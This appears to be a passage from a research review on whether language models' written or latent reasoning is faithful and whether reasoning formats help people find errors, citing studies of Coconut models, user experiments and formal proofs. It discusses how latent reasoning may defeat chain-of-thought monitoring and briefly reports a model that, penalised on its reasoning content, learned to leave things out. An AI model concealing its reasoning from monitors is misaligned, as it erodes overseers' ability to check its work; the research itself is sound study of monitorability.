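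Latent reasoning can use far fewer tokens than written steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 on PrOntoQA's logic problems, once with written steps and once as a Coconut model, which reasons latently. The model used 93 tokens per problem and got 99.3% right with written steps, compared with 9 tokens and 99.0% as a Coconut model.

When a model reasons in vectors instead of words, researchers can't check whether a planted hint appears in its written steps, or corrupt a step by rewriting a sentence. They have to intervene on the vectors instead. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent step at a time to zero. This usually changed fewer than 10% of answers to common-sense questions, but in several models it changed 10–20% or more of answers to mathematics problems. They also traced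 how a change at one step affected later ones. Each written step mainly influenced the next, but latent steps often directly influenced steps further ahead, and an early step sometimes directly influenced the last. So even if each vector could be translated perfectly into a sentence, the sentences might not form an argument in which each one leads to the next.

On logic problems, there may be no latent reasoning to translate. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the latent steps, the models almost always gave the same answer. They then trained models to answer in several modes, so that every mode benefited from the same training data. On the logic problems in PrOntoQA and ProsQA, Coconut's latent steps did not improve accuracy over direct answering, and CODI's changed it by at most 0.4 points. The apparent advantage of latent reasoning on these problems therefore came from the training.

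*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how this can happen during training. A ProsQA problem lists links such as "every wug is a dax" and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. For 405 of 500 test problems, the researchers could change one link so that the other category became the right answer. They counted how often a model that had answered the original problem correctly also switched its answer.

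As Coconut training on GPT-2 replaced the second and third written steps, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correct answers that followed the changed link fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. In the versions that did best on validation questions, the shares were:

| GPT-2 trained to | Correct answers that followed the changed link (%) |
|---|---|
| write out its steps | 72.5 |
| reason latently, Coconut | 16.6 |
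| reason latently, CODI | 3.8 |
| answer directly | 0.3 |

Coconut was the most accurate of the four on the original problems. Late in training, it got 96.8% of problems right when an edit left the answer unchanged but only 20.9% when an edit reversed it, so the edits did not simply confuse it. It must have kept the old answer in most of the reversed cases, which suggests that it relied on something other than the path through the links.

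The researchers traced the loss to the point where the reasoning becomes fully latent. When they delayed that transition, the loss also came later. Training the latent positions to predict the written steps they had replaced made the model more responsive in the later stages.

The results in mathematics are more encouraging. Jin and colleagues replaced all of Coconut's latent states with random noise at different points in training. As training went on, the noise had less effect when the model had to choose between two answers, but more effect when it had to produce the number itself.

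Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read the latent steps on such problems. In one problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find the total time. They compared each latent vector with the vectors for the words in the model's vocabulary and listed the ten closest words. The lists included 30, 40 and 70, the results of the three expected steps. Across models, they found a complete expected solution for 65–93% of correct answers, and less often for wrong ones.

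That search looked for an expected solution. A second method proposes possible steps without being given an expected solution, then checks whether the latent vectors change as predicted when the question changes. It found a solution that passed this check for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. A missing solution would therefore be a useful warning sign, but readers would have no steps to examine for most wrong answers, where they most need to find the mistake.

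These two studies used models of about a billion parameters or fewer. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", according to the TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). In published research, the term usually means running the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) objected that such techniques may make monitoring difficult or impossible.

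### Where the reasoning takes place

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that the chain of thought is only a partial interface to reasoning that happens in the hidden states. Wang compares this view with two rivals: that the reasoning happens mainly through the written words, and that extra computation is what helps, whatever form it takes.

Each of the three explanations has some evidence behind it. On certain tasks, models keep much of the benefit of a chain when meaningless filler replaces the words, which suggests that the extra computation helps. Systems that force the answer to depend on written steps support the view that the words matter, but Wang treats these systems as special cases. Wang also cites experiments in which researchers used a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer would be right before it had written the relevant reasoning.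 Other researchers improved answers by adjusting a few internal features, without any written steps. Wang calls the latent view, that the reasoning happens in the hidden states, the best default but not a final verdict, since few of these experiments held the amount of computation equal.

Wang also says it would count against the latent view if text edits repeatedly had more effect than matched changes to the hidden states. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found this with their lookup problems. But rewriting a word also changes the hidden states at every layer, so a text edit is partly a latent intervention, and a more thorough one. When the researchers changed only the hidden states, the answer usually followed the states and contradicted the written word. In normal use the states and the words agree, which is why reading the words can be useful.

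*Measuring AI Reasoning* argues that researchers should evaluate written traces directly, for faithfulness and validity, instead of relying on final answers. The paper's argument is that a single pass allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence, because a network has a fixed number of layers. A hard problem may need more, and the number may depend on intermediate results. Writing down partial results and reading them back removes the limit. In an idealised setting, a transformer that may produce $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$ can carry out any computation of $t(n)$ steps.

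The argument shows that long computations have to pass through the model's outputs, but not that those outputs must be words with their ordinary meaning. Latent-reasoning models also feed their outputs back, and get the extra depth without writing anything a person can read. The argument is also weak for short problems. The typing question needs about three inferences, which a large model can probably make in one pass, so its chain could have no effect on the answer even if chains on long problems do.

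Developers can train models for faithfulness if they can measure it, but there is still little evidence that this works. Jin and colleagues made small latent models more responsive by supervising the intermediate steps. Basu and Chakraborty reward a model when its answer depends on individual steps. They report a higher average reward than two other methods achieved (−0.13 against −0.34), but this is not an independent test because they trained the model to increase that reward. They also cite a study in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10–14 points without affecting accuracy. Somov and colleagues' training helped models follow edited rubrics but not edited checks of a claim.

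What a reward or penalty targets matters as much as the method. Google's penalty applied to the content of the reasoning, and the model learned to leave things out. Rewarding a model whenever a changed step changes its answer could make it merely fragile, like MiniMax-M2.5 when it called a "very, very slow" film good. Rewarding only changes to the answer that the edited steps support would avoid this, but it requires problems where that answer is known in advance. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could generate such problems with a program, but someone would have to write them for exam passages like ReClor's.

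## Whether structured reasoning helps people find errors

Even when a model's written steps determine its answer, readers may be unable to spot a mistake in them. The causal tests in the last section can't show whether people will find mistakes, because that depends on the readers. Researchers have to give people faulty reasoning and see whether they find the error.

### Six formats and one planted error

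In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) ran such an experiment with 50 participants. GPT-5 answered questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA and BBH (symbolic and logical puzzles). They used different prompts to get each solution in six formats, and kept 27 questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six. For nine of these questions, they made 42 altered solutions, each with a single wrong calculation or false premise.

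In one GSM8K question, a bathroom is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, and the task is to find its area in square feet. A plain solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies to get 50. A planted error might convert 60 inches to 6 feet. A Plan-and-Solve solution would start with a plan to convert both sides and multiply. A Least-to-Most solution would split the problem into smaller questions, such as how wide the room is.

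In the error-finding part, each participant saw one question in all six formats, in random order, and some of the solutions contained errors. For each solution, they chose a faulty step, "No error" or "I cannot determine". At the end of the session, they named the format they found most helpful overall.

| Format | Right step, of those who chose a step | False alarms on correct solutions | Most helpful overall (%) |
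|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the bare question | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 6 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 |
| Several sampled chains and a vote | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 26 |
| Least-to-Most | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 22 |
| Buffer of Thoughts (a general template, then its application) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 14 |

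The first column leaves out people who missed the error or couldn't decide. If they count as failures, plain text falls to 21 of 24 (87.5%) and Plan-and-Solve to 12 of 24 (50%), so the gap remains. The false alarms include "I cannot determine" answers as well as wrongly chosen steps.

The format made almost no difference to whether people noticed a problem. They flagged 92–96% of the altered solutions in every format, again counting "I cannot determine" as a flag. The format did affect whether they could find the faulty step.

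The advantage of plain text over Plan-and-Solve in locating errors is unlikely to be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 0.01 for a gap this large, even with all participants included. But six formats allow 15 such comparisons, so the result needs replication. The difference in false alarms is much weaker evidence because it rests on three responses. The same test gives 0.42 for Plan-and-Solve and 0.24 for Least-to-Most.

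### Why people preferred a format that helped them less

Plan-and-Solve won the overall vote by only 13 to 11, so participants did not reject plain text. Their answers to narrower questions were also more accurate than the overall vote suggests. Only five people said Plan-and-Solve made it easiest to see where reasoning went wrong, compared with 13 for Least-to-Most and 10 for plain text. But 16 said Plan-and-Solve made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, compared with only four for plain text. Seeing a plan apparently made people feel able to judge a solution without helping them find its mistake.

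Lim and colleagues suggest that structure shows how a solution is organised but not how important each step is. In another part of the study, 60% of responses to Plan-and-Solve identified a point where the reasoning changed approach, but participants agreed poorly on which step mattered most. Difficulty judging importance can't be the whole explanation, because participants agreed even less about Least-to-Most and still located its errors well. Plans may also make errors harder to locate by repeating material, though the experiment didn't test this. If the width of the bathroom appears in the plan, the calculation and the final step, a reader may blame the wrong step.

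Participants also rated how far they would rely on each solution. Plain text scored highest, at 4.04 out of 5, against 3.88 for Plan-and-Solve. However, participants gave these ratings for a separate question without planted errors, so the ratings can't show whether trust falls when the reasoning is wrong.

The study has other limits. All participants came from classes at one university, one model wrote all the solutions, and the error-finding part used only three questions from each benchmark. Participants saw six solutions to the same question, and comparing them may have made errors easier to notice. The altered HotpotQA solutions used only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, so the scores for those two formats partly reflect different material. The formats also differed in wording and length, and none was a logic graph or a formal proof.

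### The same steps as text and as a graph

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented the same reasoning in four displays. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to view GSM8K solutions in one of them. One display was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and showed each solution as text in highlighted steps, as lines resembling computer code, or as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose edges are the operations that connect them. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which had a planted error.

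| Display | Right verdict (%) | Faulty step found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5 | 66.1 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 |
| Interactive code | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 |

The second column is more informative than the first, because someone who called every solution wrong would have got 90% of the verdicts right, more than any group did. Each student judged only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms.

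All three interactive displays beat ordinary text, but they did not differ significantly from one another. They also shared features that the ordinary text lacked, including a summary of the problem and a colour for each variable. The benefit may therefore come from those features rather than from the graph.

These results don't contradict the first experiment. A prompt that asks for a plan changes what the model writes, whereas Zhou and colleagues reorganised existing steps to make them easier to follow. They also built their graph for this purpose. A reader can recompute each operation in it, which isn't possible with an edge that only records a shared phrase.

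### Ratings instead of errors

Many claims about interpretability are based only on ratings. In *R2IF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how they choose and fill in calls to software tools. Eight people each rated the reasoning on five tasks, but none of them had to find a mistake. The new method averaged 4.80 for interpretability, apparently out of 5, and no other version scored above 2.90. The raters also gave it 4.78 for faithfulness, but people can't tell from reading an explanation whether it produced the answer.

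Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) report a 44% improvement in interpretability in *ReFIne*. In their readability test, a language model, QwQ-32B, chose the more readable solution from each pair, and no human readers were used. The researchers also measured how often the reasoning referred to its own earlier sections, which their training had directly rewarded.

The solutions in *ReFIne* restate the problem, list the facts, give a plan and carry it out. This format resembles Plan-and-Solve, in which people found barely half of the planted errors. The *ReFIne* format may still help readers in other ways, but a preference for its layout is not evidence that they would catch more mistakes.

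### Proofs and formulas in front of readers

People's preferences also didn't match their performance when they read formal proofs. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues) describes four studies of handmade proofs. In the third, 173 people saw proofs as trees and as text, with nonsense words so that general knowledge couldn't help. They had to choose valid replacements for a step or find the incorrect parts of a summary. They ranked the trees as easier to understand but did no better with them.

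Trees may still be useful. The average score was only 2.36 out of 12, so most participants struggled too much for a difference between formats to show. The fourth study used easier proofs, but its 108 participants still averaged only 2.30 out of 6. The proofs in both studies were valid, so neither study tested whether a tree helps someone notice an invalid step.

People who know logic don't agree on what makes a proof easy to understand. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often work with formal logic compared proofs from different methods. Six found one kind of proof easier to understand as a whole, but seven found the individual steps of another kind easier. The study recorded preferences and did not test whether participants could find errors.

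Formulas may be even harder to check. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, on formulas in signal temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time. They judged whether the formulas would keep an agent safe in a simple game and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Siu told MIT News that formal methods might make systems interpretable in a restricted, abstract sense, but not for practical checking.

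Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, found a way to make such checks easier. They studied regular expressions, formulas that describe patterns of text, and used a mixture of AI-written and handmade candidates. One group read four candidates and tried to choose the correct one. Two other groups judged example strings instead, while a program eliminated candidates that disagreed with their judgements. Each group had 50 people. The table gives the percentage who reached the right result:

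| Pattern | Read the formulas | Judge examples, formulas visible | Judge examples, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of *a* and *b* | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times of day | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |

People did significantly better when they judged examples than when they read the formulas directly. This held for the words and dates tasks in both versions, and for the times task when the formulas were hidden. In the dates task, all four candidates were wrong, so the right response was to reject them all. Of the people who read the formulas directly, 13 regularly used regular expressions, but none of those 13 got both the words and dates tasks right.

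The first pattern shows why examples help. It requires at least two letters, with a *b* in every even position. Nineteen people chose a formula that accepts only words of even length. The word "aba" exposes the mistake because it fits the description but the formula rejects it. Anyone who understands the description can tell that "aba" should be accepted, even if they can't read the formula.

The same method could help with the typing question. Suppose one translation correctly states that people who can't use a computer can't write the essays, and another reverses the conditional. A program could describe someone who can use a computer but can't write essays with a word processor, and ask whether the passage allows this. A reader who answers yes has rejected the reversed formula without having to read logical notation.

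Prasad and colleagues did not test passages like this one. Their method needs a program that can decide whether two formulas are equivalent, which is impossible for first-order logic in general but possible when every predicate describes a single thing, as in the typing question. The method also needs several candidates that differ where the mistake is. LINC already produces ten translations of each problem, but comparing them would not reveal a mistake that all ten shared.

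### What the reader still has to work out

These results broadly fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help mainly when they let people verify an answer. They compared 29 results from earlier experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, one of which involved logical reasoning, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, so their comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that directly varied whether people could verify the answer.

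For the typing question, their argument favours a proof over a logic graph. A correct graph shows the two conditional statements in the passage, and a reader can check each against its sentence. But the reader still has to work out that B follows from them, which is the original problem. The graph may help with that, or show that a "not" was lost, but it doesn't verify the answer. The paths in Raman and colleagues' knowledge graphs were even less helpful, since people rated most of them irrelevant.

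A proof supplies the missing steps. If its premises match the passage and every step is valid, B must be true. An invalid step doesn't rule B out, because B might still follow by another route. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where a path that runs through a wall doesn't show that there is no way out. A reader who finds an invalid step therefore has to solve the problem without help, and may wrongly reject a correct answer.

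When a solver does the reasoning from formulas, the reader only has to check the translation into formulas. People did badly at that kind of task in the experiments with formulas, so adding concrete cases to the formulas is promising.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability for a single decision. But they accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what an AI does well, or help developers debug it.

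Many exam questions ask for the *best* option, such as the one that most weakens an argument, so checking an answer means comparing it with the others. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that showing the path to one exit wouldn't help much, but showing the shortest path to each would, because the reader could compare them. By the same logic, someone checking a "most weakens" answer would need to see the reasoning for all four options.
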